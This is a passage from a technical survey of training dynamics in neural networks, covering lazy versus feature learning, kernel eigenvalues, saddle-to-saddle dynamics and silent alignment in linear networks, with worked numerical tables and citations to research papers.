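K does not depend on the targets. For an infinitely wide network, the kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and evaluating it on the training inputs gives the eigenvalues. The targets determine the coefficients c_k(0), which measure how much of the loss lies along each eigenvector. Relabelling a dataset therefore changes how much there is to learn along each eigenvector, but not how fast it is learned.

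Linear networks show how far this departs from learning with small weights. In a very wide one, W_1ᵀW_1 and W_2W_2ᵀ both start close to pε² times the identity matrix and barely change. The overall map then follows

dW/dt = 2pε² (Σ_yx − W Σ_xx)

This is the one-layer equation sped up by a factor of 2pε². On the two-input dataset, a network with a million hidden units and ε = 0.01 learns the strong and weak directions at the same rate, and its loss falls as 5 exp(−400t).

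When input variances are unequal, the size of the initial weights can reverse the order of learning. A lazy two-layer network learns directions in the same order as a one-layer network. In the earlier example with input variances 4 and 1, it therefore learns the first direction four times as fast as the second. A network with small initial weights learns the second direction first.

For nonlinear networks, the order of learning given by the kernel helps explain spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly oscillating ones. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues had remarked that small eigenvalues usually belong to noisier patterns, and that in one standard kernel these are the high frequencies. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Ghosh and colleagues (2022) later analysed spectral bias in the kernel regime, where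 eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues are learned faster.

A small case makes the connection concrete. Let the inputs be spread evenly around a circle, and let the network have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Without bias terms, Jacot and colleagues' formula gives a kernel proportional to sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ for two inputs separated by an angle φ between 0 and π. Its eigenvectors are waves around the circle:

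| Oscillations around the circle | Eigenvalue, relative to the largest | Time to halve the error, relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 36 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 94 |

Without bias terms, waves with 3, 5 or any higher odd number of oscillations have eigenvalue zero, and no network of this kind can produce them. Design choices such as whether to include bias terms can therefore change which patterns a network learns and how quickly. On MNIST, raising the strength of the bias terms from 0.1 to 1 made the gap between the first and second eigenvalues about ten times larger.

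Lazy training makes networks more predictable but can make them perform worse. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data generated by a network with three hidden units. As they increased the initial weights, the error on new data rose until it matched that of the linearised model. Convolutional networks for image classification also did worse when lazy, performing no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. Lazy networks seem to lack feature learning, in which the hidden weights change direction substantially to suit the task.

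### Lazy along some directions only

Between the two limits, a network can be lazy along some directions and learn features along others. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, showed this for two-layer linear networks with random weights and many hidden units. For white inputs and an output that starts near zero, their result reduces to one equation per direction:

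du_k/dt = 2 √(u_k² + p²ε⁴) (s_k − u_k)

While u_k is far below pε², the square root is constant and the direction grows at the lazy rate. Once u_k is far above pε², the square root is close to u_k and the equation becomes the sigmoid law for small weights. If the network has many more hidden units than inputs and outputs, every u_k starts below pε².

Solving the equation for the two-input dataset shows the gradual change from one regime to the other:

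| Threshold pε² | Half-time, strong direction (s = 3) | Half-time, weak direction (s = 1) | Progress of the weak direction when the strong one is halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 2.64 | 4% |
| 0.000001 | 2.60 | 7.25 | 0.009% |

Tu and colleagues applied their result to recovering a low-rank d × d matrix from a noisy copy. A fully lazy network fits signal and noise at the same speed, so it never gets close to the true matrix. With a lower threshold and a signal of rank five, five of the network's singular values crossed the threshold, sped up, and converged while the rest were still small. The error on the true matrix was lowest in the short period after those five converged and before the network slowly fitted the noise. Lowering the threshold further reduces the best achievable error but lengthens training.

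A network is lazy throughout training if pε² exceeds the largest singular value it has to fit. The targets therefore affect whether training is lazy, but not the speeds once it is. In Tu and colleagues' low-rank task, the singular values of the signal are proportional to d. The network then needs more than roughly d² hidden units to stay lazy with a small initial output, or about a million for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Tu and colleagues suggest this could be why the lazy regime is rare in practice. If the target has full rank and smaller singular values, a width just above d can be enough.

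The proof covers only linear networks that are much wider than their inputs and outputs. In simulations, the equation was also accurate for narrower networks. Whether nonlinear networks have the same mixture is an open question in the paper.

### Layers that start at different sizes

The single path that started at 10 and 0 was lazy because its two layers were so unequal. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) studied this imbalance separately from the overall scale. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared sizes of a unit's outgoing and incoming weights, so an imbalance at the start lasts throughout training. Kunin and colleagues solved the equations for a linear network with several inputs, one hidden unit and one output.

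If the outgoing weight is much larger than the incoming weights, the incoming weights move almost directly to the solution and the kernel hardly changes, so training is lazy even if the initial output is tiny. If the weights in both layers are small and balanced, the incoming weights first turn towards the target and then grow, which gives the sigmoidal learning curve of the exact solutions.

With much larger incoming weights, training has two phases. The outgoing weight first quickly fits whatever it can without a change in the direction of the incoming weights, and then that direction slowly turns. Suppose the incoming weights have length 10 and start at an angle of 60 degrees to a target of length 1, and the outgoing weight starts near zero. The quick phase takes about 0.05 units of time and removes a quarter of the loss. The incoming weights then take about 250 units to come within 8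 degrees of the target. A network can therefore look lazy early in training and learn features much later.

Imbalance also explains why width makes linear networks lazy when both layers have weights of the same typical size. The incoming and outgoing weights of a direction are two random vectors with one entry per hidden unit. In a wide network they are nearly perpendicular, because products with random signs mostly cancel. The first layer's weights are therefore large along the incoming vector and close to zero along the outgoing vector, and the reverse is true of the second layer's weights. In Tu and colleagues' equation, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is u_k/√(u_k² + p²ε⁴), so they line up as the direction crosses the threshold. Kunin and colleagues derived the same equation for a special starting point, with the conserved imbalance in place of 2pε².

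Imbalance has a different effect in ReLU networks. When a ReLU unit's incoming weights change direction, the set of inputs that activate it changes, and so does the kernel. Larger outgoing weights make the direction change faster. In Kunin and colleagues' experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, a small overall scale combined with larger outgoing weights gave the fastest feature learning and the lowest error on new data. Larger incoming weights kept the set of inputs that activate each unit almost fixed and made training lazy at first.

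They found related effects in bigger models. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, shrinking the initial weights of the embedding considerably shortened the delay between memorising the training examples and generalising to new ones. The embedding is the first layer and holds less than 6% of the parameters.

### Exponential loss curves without a fixed kernel

Since a fixed kernel produces an exponential loss curve, researchers often take such a curve as a sign of lazy training. Zhang and colleagues tested how the loss curve depends on the scale and structure of the initial weights, using linear networks and data whose Σ_yx has singular values in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

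With independent random weights, increasing their scale gradually shortened the plateaus, as expected from the table of thresholds. At intermediate scales, the training path passed farther from the saddles and the plateaus were less distinct, but the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

Zhang and colleagues then started from large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation. Low rank means that the network's effective width is small, so it would need few hidden units to compute the same function. The loss first fell exponentially and only then showed plateaus and sigmoid drops, a pattern they believe nobody had observed before. When the initial weights had exactly the rank the task required, the loss fell in one rapid exponential drop with no plateau.

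The sigmoid law for aligned, balanced weights reproduces both results on the two-input dataset. If the strong direction starts at strength 10, well above its target of 3, and the weak one starts at 10⁻⁶, the loss falls from 25 to about 0.5 within 0.7 units of time, because the strong direction has no saddle to escape from. The loss then stays near 0.5 until the weak direction is halfway to its target, at time 6.9. If both directions start at strength 10, the loss falls from 65 to nearly zero without a pause.

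The second run's loss curve resembles that of lazy training, but its kernel is far from constant. The kernel's eigenvalue along direction k is 2u_k, so it drops from 20 to 6 for the strong direction and from 20 to 2 for the weak one. The final approach to the target is exponential in both cases, at rates 2s_k set by Σ_yx. The network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also ended up with low-rank weights, the feature-learning solution for a linear network.

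A fixed kernel implies an exponential loss curve, but the loss can also fall exponentially when the kernel changes. A smooth exponential drop may only mean that the weights started away from any saddle and that the network had enough effective width for the task. Comparing the kernel before and after training is a more direct test of whether it stayed fixed. Kunin and colleagues do this with a distance that is zero when the two kernels are equal up to scale.

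Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the strength of feature learning depends on how close the initial weights are to those of a network with low effective width. Small random weights are close because they are near zero, and a network with all-zero weights has an effective width of zero. Large low-rank weights are also close, but large independent random weights are not.

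## Small initial weights and the effect of depth, from 2019

A two-layer linear network with small initial weights learns its directions one at a time, but "small" depends on the data. Suppose the inputs are white and the data contain two directions, with singular values 4 and 2. The sigmoid law for two layers gives these times:

| Initial strength u_0 | Strong direction reaches 90% of its final strength | Weak direction reaches 10% of its final strength |
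|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.17 | 3.08 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.77 |

Starting from a strength of 10⁻⁶, the network nearly finishes learning the strong direction before it visibly starts learning the weak one. Starting from 0.01, the weak direction is already at 23% when the strong one reaches 90%, so the two learning curves overlap. The change from sequential to overlapping learning occurs at an initial strength of about 0.0014, or individual weights of about 0.04.

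### The limit of vanishing weights

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, showed that each direction's learning curve becomes a step as the initial weight size ε shrinks to zero. They measured time in units of ln(1/ε) because the wait before learning grows without limit. In these units, a direction's strength is zero until time 1/s_k and takes its final value immediately afterwards. For singular values 4 and 2, the steps come at 0.25 and 0.5. With initial weights of 0.001, the two directions reach half their final strength at 0.28 and 0.53, already close to those limits.

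Between two steps, the network's overall map contains only the directions learned so far, so stopping training there gives a low-rank model without an explicit limit on rank. Gidel and colleagues identify this model with the best fit of that rank to the data. This is true for white inputs and for networks trained to reproduce their own input. In other cases, the network may first learn directions that the best fit leaves out, as in the earlier example with one hidden unit.

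They also proved a version for gradient descent with finite steps, which the exact solutions of 2013 did not cover. The network learns direction k after about ln(1/ε)/(η s_k) steps if the learning rate η is small compared with the gaps between singular values. The proof requires η below 0.125 for singular values 4 and 2, but below 0.062 for 1 and 0.9, even though the largest singular value is four times smaller.

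The theorems assume that the initial weights are aligned and that the input patterns r_k are nearly eigenvectors of Σ_xx. For the second assumption, the mismatch (0 is a perfect match) was 0.028 for MNIST, 0.030 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 0.17 for a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. Assuming white inputs instead gave a mismatch of about 0.7 on all three. The second assumption therefore fits the data well, though the limit theorem strictly requires a mismatch that vanishes faster than the initial weights do.

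In a simulation, Gidel and colleagues trained networks to reproduce 20-dimensional inputs that varied mainly along five hidden factors. The two-layer network's total strength rose very nearly in steps, one per factor, while the one-layer network learned the factors together.

### A threshold for finite weights

Initial weights are not infinitesimal in practice, so Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, looked for the largest initial strength at which learning still happens in stages. They call the learning of two directions incremental if, at some moment, the stronger one is above a chosen high fraction of its final strength while the weaker one is below a chosen low fraction of its own. The high fraction must be more than 3/4 and the low one less than 1/4, as with the 90% and 10% used above.

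Both directions start at the same strength u_0. What matters then is the ratio r = s_1/s_2 and the size of u_0 relative to s_2. For 90% and 10%, the sigmoid law gives a threshold of approximately

u_0 = s_2 (r · 9^(r+1))^(−1/(r−1))

The exponent grows without limit as r approaches 1, so the threshold falls toward zero as the singular values get closer together. With s_2 = 1, the threshold is 0.0007 for r = 2 and about 4 × 10⁻²¹ for r = 1.1. This is what Gissin and colleagues mean by saying that two-layer models need exponentially small initial weights. They found the same dependence for gradient descent with finite steps, and concluded that staged learning is possible in shallow models but hard to see in practice.

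### More layers

Let L now stand for the number of weight matrices instead of the loss, and consider one direction whose signal passes through L weights a_1, ..., a_L. The strength u is their product. Gradient flow gives each weight a growth rate of (s − u) times the product of all the other weights. If all the weights start equal, they stay equal, and the common value a follows

da/dt = a^(L−1) (s − a^L)

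Since u = a^L, its rate of change is L a^(L−1) times that of a, which gives

du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

Saxe and colleagues derived this equation in 2013. It reduces to the one-layer exponential for L = 1 and to the sigmoid law for L = 2. As with two layers, the derivation assumes white inputs and initial weights that are aligned and balanced, here across all L matrices.

While the weights are small, da/dt is about s a^(L−1). A weight that starts at ε therefore reaches 1 after a time of ln(1/ε)/s if L = 2, and (ε^−(L−2) − 1)/((L−2)s) if L is larger. For s = 1:

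| Weight matrices | Escape time from ε = 0.1 | Escape time from ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 333 | 333,333 |

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) found the same scaling for random weights that are neither aligned nor balanced. The escape time is of order ln(1/ε) at depth two and ε^−(L−2) at greater depths L. Rawal and DeWeese found that in smooth nonlinear networks, the exponent depends on the number of layers with small weights, not on the total depth.

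Depth makes the wait longer, but it also separates directions more sharply. Gissin and colleagues proved that with three or more weight matrices, the threshold shrinks only as a power of r − 1. The power is L/(L−2), so the threshold falls as the cube of r − 1 at depth three and as its square at depth four. Solving the equations for the 90% and 10% criterion with s_2 = 1 gives:

| Ratio s_1/s_2 | Largest initial strength, L = 2 | The same as a single weight | Largest initial strength, L = 3 | The same as a single weight |
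|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.000008 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| 1.1 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00009 | 0.045 |

A three-layer network with initial weights of 0.04, an ordinary size, can learn two directions one after the other when their singular values differ by 10%. A two-layer network would need initial weights smaller than one ten-billionth to do the same.

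The reason is that the weaker direction grows less in deeper networks while the stronger one is being learned. In the earlier two-layer example, with singular values 4 and 2 and an initial strength u_0 of 10⁻⁶, the weak direction was at 0.002 when the strong one was halfway to its final value. In a three-layer network it is only at 0.000008. As u_0 shrinks, the weak direction's strength at this point falls only as u_0^(1 − s_2/s_1) with two layers, but in proportion to u_0 with more. The deeper network is slower, however, with the strong direction getting halfway at time 1.9 with two layers and at about 25 with three.

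### When a head start beats a stronger correlation

So far both directions have started at the same strength. At depth three, the weights follow the quadratic growth law, so a direction with a lower singular value can be learned first if it starts sufficiently stronger than the other.

Suppose direction A has s = 2 and weights that start at 0.004, while direction B has s = 1 and weights that start at 0.010. Leaving out the factor that slows growth near the end, the times to reach 1 are:

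| | Direction A (s = 2, start 0.004) | Direction B (s = 1, start 0.010) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weight matrices | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Three weight matrices | 124.5 | 99 |

At depth two, the network learns A first, as expected from the data. It would learn B first only if A's weights started below 0.0001. At depth three, it learns B first, and A's strength is still below 0.00001 when B is halfway. Restoring the omitted factor changes the times at depth three by less than one unit. In general, a network of depth three or more first learns the direction with the larger value of s w^(L−2), so each extra layer increases the influence of the starting sizes relative to the data.

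The reversal depends on the aligned start, and small misalignments can undo it. Suppose that, at depth three, B's path through the hidden layers also has faint links to A's input and output patterns. Near zero, these stray links grow in proportion to B's own weights raised to the power s_A/s_B = 2. While B's weights grow a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, the stray links grow ten-thousandfold, so links that start at 0.0001, a hundredth of the size of B's weights, catch up. B's path then also carries a large part of A. Independent random weights produce stray links about as large as the weights themselves, so in a deep linear network with random weights, starting sizes affect the order much less than the aligned example suggests.

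### From saddle to saddle with random weights

Jacot and colleagues fixed a random set of weights, multiplied all of them by a factor α, and let α go to zero. In this limit, the network leaves the saddle at the origin along a path on which it behaves like a network with a single hidden unit per layer. On this path, under squared error with white inputs, it learns the direction with the largest singular value of Σ_yx. The path is the same for every random start, apart from a rotation of the hidden layers that doesn't affect the output. They proved this with probability 1 for networks with up to three weight matrices, and with probability at least 1/2 for deeper ones. The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks because they could not rule out that such a network gets stuck near the origin.

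They conjectured that the network then moves from saddle to saddle, with the rank of its map growing until the network fits the data. This is hard to prove for two reasons. First, the network might approach the next saddle along a direction that has no component in the escape direction. Second, with three or more matrices, the later saddles differ in shape from the one at the origin, because the loss curves upwards along the directions the network has already learned. As of September 2025, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) listed proofs for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and described the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

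Jacot and colleagues trained a network with four weight matrices and 100 hidden units per layer on matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from some of its entries. The true 10 × 10 matrix had rank 3, and the training loss showed three plateaus. In another experiment, they trained on 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1. With small initial weights, the error on the remaining entries approached zero. With large ones, the network learned a matrix of almost full rank and did no better on those entries than guessing zero for all of them.

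They place the boundary between these two regimes where the hidden-layer width times the variance of the initial weights is of order one, whatever the depth. This product is the quantity pε² that separates lazy from sigmoidal growth in two-layer networks. As the network gets wider, the plateaus disappear above the boundary and get longer below it.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the same sequence as an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning. It trains a rank-1 model until the gradient vanishes. If the loss can still fall, it adds a tiny component along the direction in which the loss drops fastest, trains all the components together, and repeats. They proved that gradient flow on a two-layer factorisation follows the first stage of this algorithm as the initial weights shrink. For the later stages, they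 had to assume that the weights arrive at each saddle with some displacement along the escape direction.

With complete data and white inputs, the algorithm reproduces the familiar order, because removing the strongest direction leaves the next strongest as the largest. When data are missing, each new component depends on the current model's errors on the visible entries, so a single decomposition at the start of training no longer fixes the order. Li and colleagues used such a case to refute a conjecture that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. In their example, six of the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix were known. Gradient flow found a rank-1 completion whose singular values summed to 20,002, rather than a rank-2 completion with a sum of 400.

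The main experiments used a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with about 30% of its entries visible. The two largest eigenvalues of the full matrix, 17.4 and 8.9, differ by a factor of two. But the matrix that matters early in training is built from the visible entries alone, and its top eigenvalues are 6.2 and 5.4. Because these are so close, making the initial strength 1,000 times smaller reduces the leftover in the second direction by a factor of only 2.5 at depth two. In the experiments, the two-layer model needed far smaller initial weights than deeper ones to pass close to the saddles. Models with three or four weight matrices found good low-rank solutions from an initial scale of 0.001. Using more than three matrices brought little further improvement.

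*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, also finds that networks typically learn singular values one by one when their initial weights are small. But when training starts farther from the origin, the layers can keep a greater number of sizeable singular values than the task requires. The survey concludes that the preference for low rank is limited to nearly balanced starts. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the analysis of the escape from the origin requires initial weights below a bound that does not depend on the problem's dimension. Extending the analysis to later training can require initial weights that shrink as a power of that dimension.

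### Very deep networks

The escape times in the table of depths grow very quickly with depth because the individual weights start at the same size at every depth. Saxe and colleagues instead fixed the initial strength u_0 of the whole product, so a deeper network starts with larger individual weights. They also let the learning rate vary with depth. The steepest curvature along the path is proportional to L, so the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/L.

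With s = 1, u_0 = 0.001 and a learning rate equal to the inverse of that curvature, the depth equation implies that getting halfway takes about 7 steps for two weight matrices, 27 for three, 315 for ten, and 1,005 in the limit of infinite depth. Saxe and colleagues stress that depth adds a finite delay, but the delay is large here because it is inversely proportional to u_0. If u_0 is 0.1 instead, getting halfway takes about 2 steps for two matrices and 10 for infinitely many.

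To test the theory, they trained linear networks on MNIST at 15 depths, from 3 to 100 layers counting the input and output, or 2 to 99 weight matrices. Each hidden layer had 1,000 units, and training started from aligned weights with u_0 = 0.001. For each depth, they tried 20 learning rates and kept the one that trained fastest. As predicted, the number of steps needed to bring the training error below a fixed threshold levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/L.

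Saxe and colleagues found that learning time kept growing with depth when they used independent random weights, even if they scaled the weights so that signals kept their average size from layer to layer. The product of many such matrices has a few very large singular values and many tiny ones, so most directions start with almost no strength. Random orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, and their product is also orthogonal, so every direction starts at strength 1. With them, learning time did not grow with depth. Training each layer beforehand to reproduce its own input worked equally well. The advantage over independent random weights was modest at around six layers, a typical depth for large applications in 2013, and became pronounced only in much deeper networks.

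## How random initial weights line up with the data, from 2021

The exact solutions of 2013 assume that each hidden unit's weights already point along the data's directions. Real training starts from random weights, which generally don't. In 2021, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan explained how small random weights can become aligned, an effect they called silent alignment and analysed in linear networks with a single output. The weights turn towards the data's directions while they are still tiny, and the loss hardly changes until they have done so.

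With one output, Σ_yx has only one singular value s and one input pattern r. Take a hidden unit with a vector of incoming weights g and one outgoing weight h. As long as the network's output is negligible, gradient flow reduces to

dg/dt = s h r, dh/dt = s (r·g)

The component of the incoming weights along r grows like exp(st), while the component perpendicular to r keeps its initial value. Suppose s = 1, the outgoing weight and the component along r both start at 0.0001, and the perpendicular component is 0.0005. The incoming weights then start at 79 degrees to r. By time 5 they are within 2 degrees of r, but a network with only this unit has reduced its loss by less than 0.05%. The network gets halfway to the target only at time 9.2.

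Atanasov and colleagues followed this process through the neural tangent kernel. If H is the sum of the squared outgoing weights, the kernel of a linear network with one output is

K(x, x′) = H (x·x′) + Σ_i (g_i·x)(g_i·x′)

In a wide network with random weights, the kernel is roughly proportional to x·x′, so it is about equally large along all input directions. After alignment, each g_i equals h_i r, and the kernel becomes H [x·x′ + (r·x)(r·x′)], which is twice as large along r as along any perpendicular direction. From then on, H grows but the kernel's shape stays the same. For white inputs, the trained network computes the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel, even though that kernel differs from the initial one.

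Unequal input variances can weaken silent alignment because the weights may have to change direction again after the loss starts to fall. This happens in the spiked data that Watanabe and colleagues studied.

### Several outputs: one growth rate for each direction

With several outputs, Σ_yx has several directions, and the weights grow along all of them at once. Zhang and colleagues proved that the strongest one takes over. Let g_i be the incoming and h_i the outgoing weight vector of unit i. When all weights are of size ε, the overall map W is of order ε², so WΣ_xx is negligible next to Σ_yx, and gradient flow becomes a linear system:

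dg_i/dt = Σ_yxᵀ h_i, dh_i/dt = Σ_yx g_i

Each unit's weights evolve independently of the other units' weights. If we stack h_i on top of g_i to form a vector θ_i, then dθ_i/dt = M θ_i, where M has Σ_yx in its upper right block, Σ_yxᵀ in its lower left block, and zeros elsewhere.

Since Σ_yx r_k = s_k q_k and Σ_yxᵀ q_k = s_k r_k, the stacked vector (q_k, r_k) is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue s_k, and (q_k, −r_k) is one with eigenvalue −s_k. Every vector perpendicular to all of these has eigenvalue zero. The solution is therefore

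θ_i(t) = Σ_k [A_ik exp(s_k t) (q_k, r_k) + B_ik exp(−s_k t) (q_k, −r_k)] + a constant vector

Here A_ik is half the sum of q_k·h_i and r_k·g_i at the start, and B_ik is half their difference.

The B terms decay, so along each direction a unit's incoming and outgoing weights become equal. This is the balanced, aligned state that Saxe and colleagues had assumed. If A_ik is negative, both weight vectors point the opposite way, so their product still has the right sign. The growth factor exp(s_k t) is the same in every unit, so a unit's random initial weights permanently fix its share of each direction.

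The component along the top direction starts at about ε and reaches order one at time T = ln(1/ε)/s_1. By then, direction k has grown by a factor of exp(s_k T) = ε^(−s_k/s_1), so its size is

ε^(1 − s_k/s_1)

The decaying terms and the constant vector are still of order ε or smaller, so everything outside the top direction is at most of order ε^(1 − s_2/s_1), which completes the proof. The result holds with probability one because random weights almost never start with a component of exactly zero along the top direction.

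How much this separates the directions depends on the ratio of the singular values:

| s_2/s_1 | Weights along the second direction when the first reaches 1, for ε = 10⁻⁴ | The same for ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε needed to bring them down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 10⁻³ |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

At a ratio of 0.5, the network has almost finished learning one direction before it starts on the next. At 0.9, there is no real separation for any initial weights used in practice. The theorem is exact for the linear system, which approximates the network only until the first direction nears its final strength.

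In the linear system, summing A_ik² over p hidden units gives about pε²/2, so a direction grows as if it had started aligned with strength u_0 = pε²/2. The equation that Tu and colleagues derived for mixed lazy and feature learning gives the same value. The half-time therefore depends on width only logarithmically. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and s = 1, going from 100 to 1,000 hidden units shortens it from 7.3 to 6.1. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, adding units to a linear network had little effect on the loss curve, provided there were enough units to learn every direction.

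If the largest singular value occurs r times, the theorem applies to those r directions together. They grow at the same rate, so the network learns them all in one stage, and the next largest singular value governs the size of everything else. Zhang and colleagues tested this on data with three directions whose singular values followed a power law. The plateaus shortened as the exponent fell. At exponent zero, the three values were equal and only the initial plateau remained.

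### Why alignment produces stages

Besides alignment during the first plateau, two other properties of gradient flow are needed to make the network stop at an intermediate solution.

The first is that low-rank weights stay low-rank. Without the small-weight approximation, the equations for unit i are

dg_i/dt = Eᵀ h_i, dh_i/dt = E g_i, where E = Σ_yx − WΣ_xx

The matrix E changes during training but is the same for every unit. If the weights of three units satisfy θ_3 = 2θ_1 − θ_2 at some moment, both sides then change at the same rate, so the relation holds for the rest of training. The weights that satisfy it form an invariant manifold, a smooth set of points that the system never leaves once it is there.

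Each independent relation of this kind makes one unit redundant, which lowers the effective width by one. Here, the network could drop unit 3, adjust the outgoing weights of units 1 and 2, and still compute the same function. If the weights of all 1,000 units in a network are multiples of (q_1, r_1), its effective width is 1, and gradient flow can't raise it.

The other property is that the solutions of narrow networks reappear as stationary points of wider ones. A network with one hidden unit, trained on the two-input dataset (s_1 = 3, s_2 = 1), ends up with the strong direction at strength 3 and a loss of 0.5. Replacing that unit with two copies, each with its weights divided by √2, gives a wider network that computes the same function. E is therefore unchanged, and the gradient of each copy is a multiple of the original unit's gradient, which is zero. This point is the best possible fit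 for the one-unit network but a saddle for the two-unit network, because adding a little of the weak direction to one copy's weights and subtracting the same amount from the other's lowers the loss. The crosstalk from the two copies then cancels, while their contributions to the weak direction add.

Early growth takes the weights close to the manifold of effective width 1, where the network behaves like a one-unit network and moves toward that network's best solution. Near that solution, E is close to zero along the learned direction and still equals Σ_yx along the others. The remaining components are small and again follow a linear system, now with s_2 as the largest singular value, and the process repeats.

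For white inputs, direction 2 has size ε^(1 − s_2/s_1) when direction 1 finishes. It then grows at rate s_2 and reaches order one at time ln(1/ε)/s_2 after the start of training. This matches the step times that Gidel and colleagues found for aligned weights. On the two-input dataset with ε = 10⁻⁴, the two directions emerge at times of about 3.1 and 9.2.

A linear network with a single output has no later stages, because one hidden unit is enough to compute any linear function with one output. The best solution at effective width 1 is therefore already the best overall, and the only saddle is at zero. The same is true of linear networks with a single input.

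Jacot and colleagues had already described a version of these nested networks for linear networks of any depth. If a narrow network gains extra units with zero weights, and its hidden layers are then rotated in any way, gradient flow keeps it equivalent to the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units, including convolution kernels and attention heads. The relations that training preserves depend on how a unit's output varies with its incoming weights:

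| Output of a unit as a function of its incoming weights | Relation that gradient flow preserves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any function | Two units have identical weights | All networks |
| Zero when the incoming weights are zero | A unit has only zero weights | Units that square their sum |
| Proportional to the size of the incoming weights | Two units have proportional weights | ReLU (positive factors only) |
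| Linear in the incoming weights | Any linear dependence among units | Linear networks |

Each row of the table corresponds to a way of embedding a narrow network's stationary points in a wider one. Fukumizu and Amari found the first two in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues added the others. Each row also has the properties of the rows above it, so linear units have all four kinds of relation. Low rank therefore means low effective width in a linear network, but not in general.

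Staged learning also requires the weights to start near a manifold whose effective width is too small for the task. Jacot and colleagues compared the distances from random weights to the nearest saddle and to the nearest perfect solution as the hidden layers widen. The distance to the saddle is of order √(pε²). If pε² is large, a two-layer network has a perfect solution much closer, at a distance of order 1/√(pε²). If pε² is small, the saddle is close and the nearest solution is a distance of order one away. This dependence on pε² is a geometric counterpart of the threshold between lazy and sigmoidal learning.

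### Later saddles and their order

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for the later stages is heuristic. A path that passes near an invariant manifold drifts away from it as the neglected directions grow. Nobody has worked out in general how close the path must be to the manifold to reach the next saddle before drifting away.

The order in which the network visits the saddles is also difficult to prove. With 32 directions, there are 32 saddles of effective width 1 and 496 of effective width 2, counting each input-output map once. When the inputs are white, the singular values of Σ_yx determine the order. With a general Σ_xx, the part of Σ_yx that remains after each stage depends on which saddle the network has just reached, so the original singular values no longer determine the order. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the current saddle alone determines the next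 one. In some other dynamical systems, the next saddle depends on earlier ones too.

A diagonal linear network is a simpler model in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, and the output is the sum of a_j b_j x_j over the coordinates. The weights don't have to align with the data, because each pair is tied to one coordinate, but the coordinates still affect one another through Σ_xx. For this model, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) predicts every saddle visited during training and the time of every jump, in the limit of small initial weights.

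### Thousands of directions at once

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, obtained the full sequence for ordinary two-layer linear networks with white inputs, though only from a special kind of random start. The outgoing weights start at zero. The units' incoming weight vectors have random directions, are perpendicular to one another and have length √(2ρ), so ρ plays the role of ε². Because there are fewer hidden units than inputs, these vectors initially span a random part of the input space and have to turn towards the relevant part.

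For this start, gradient flow has an exact solution at all times, which Fukumizu first found in 1998 for balanced weights. As ρ shrinks, training separates into two phases:

- At any fixed time, the singular values of the overall map are still of order ρ and the loss is at its initial value, but the map's singular vectors are already turning towards those of Σ_yx.
- At times proportional to ln(1/ρ), the singular values grow to their final sizes. By time c ln(1/ρ), the network has learned every singular value above 1/(2c) and none below it.

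Direction k thus emerges at time ln(1/ρ)/(2s_k), which agrees with the earlier ln(1/ε)/s_k. If ρ = 10⁻⁸, singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 emerge at times 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. Between these times the map is the best approximation of its rank, and Martin and colleagues checked that each of these points is a saddle. The sequence ends early if there are fewer hidden units than directions.

When the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units grow large in proportion to one another, the network has very many directions to learn, and the separate steps merge into a threshold that moves continuously down the list of singular values. The remaining loss at any moment comes entirely from the singular values below the threshold. By contrast, stopping linear regression early leaves weak directions partly learned.
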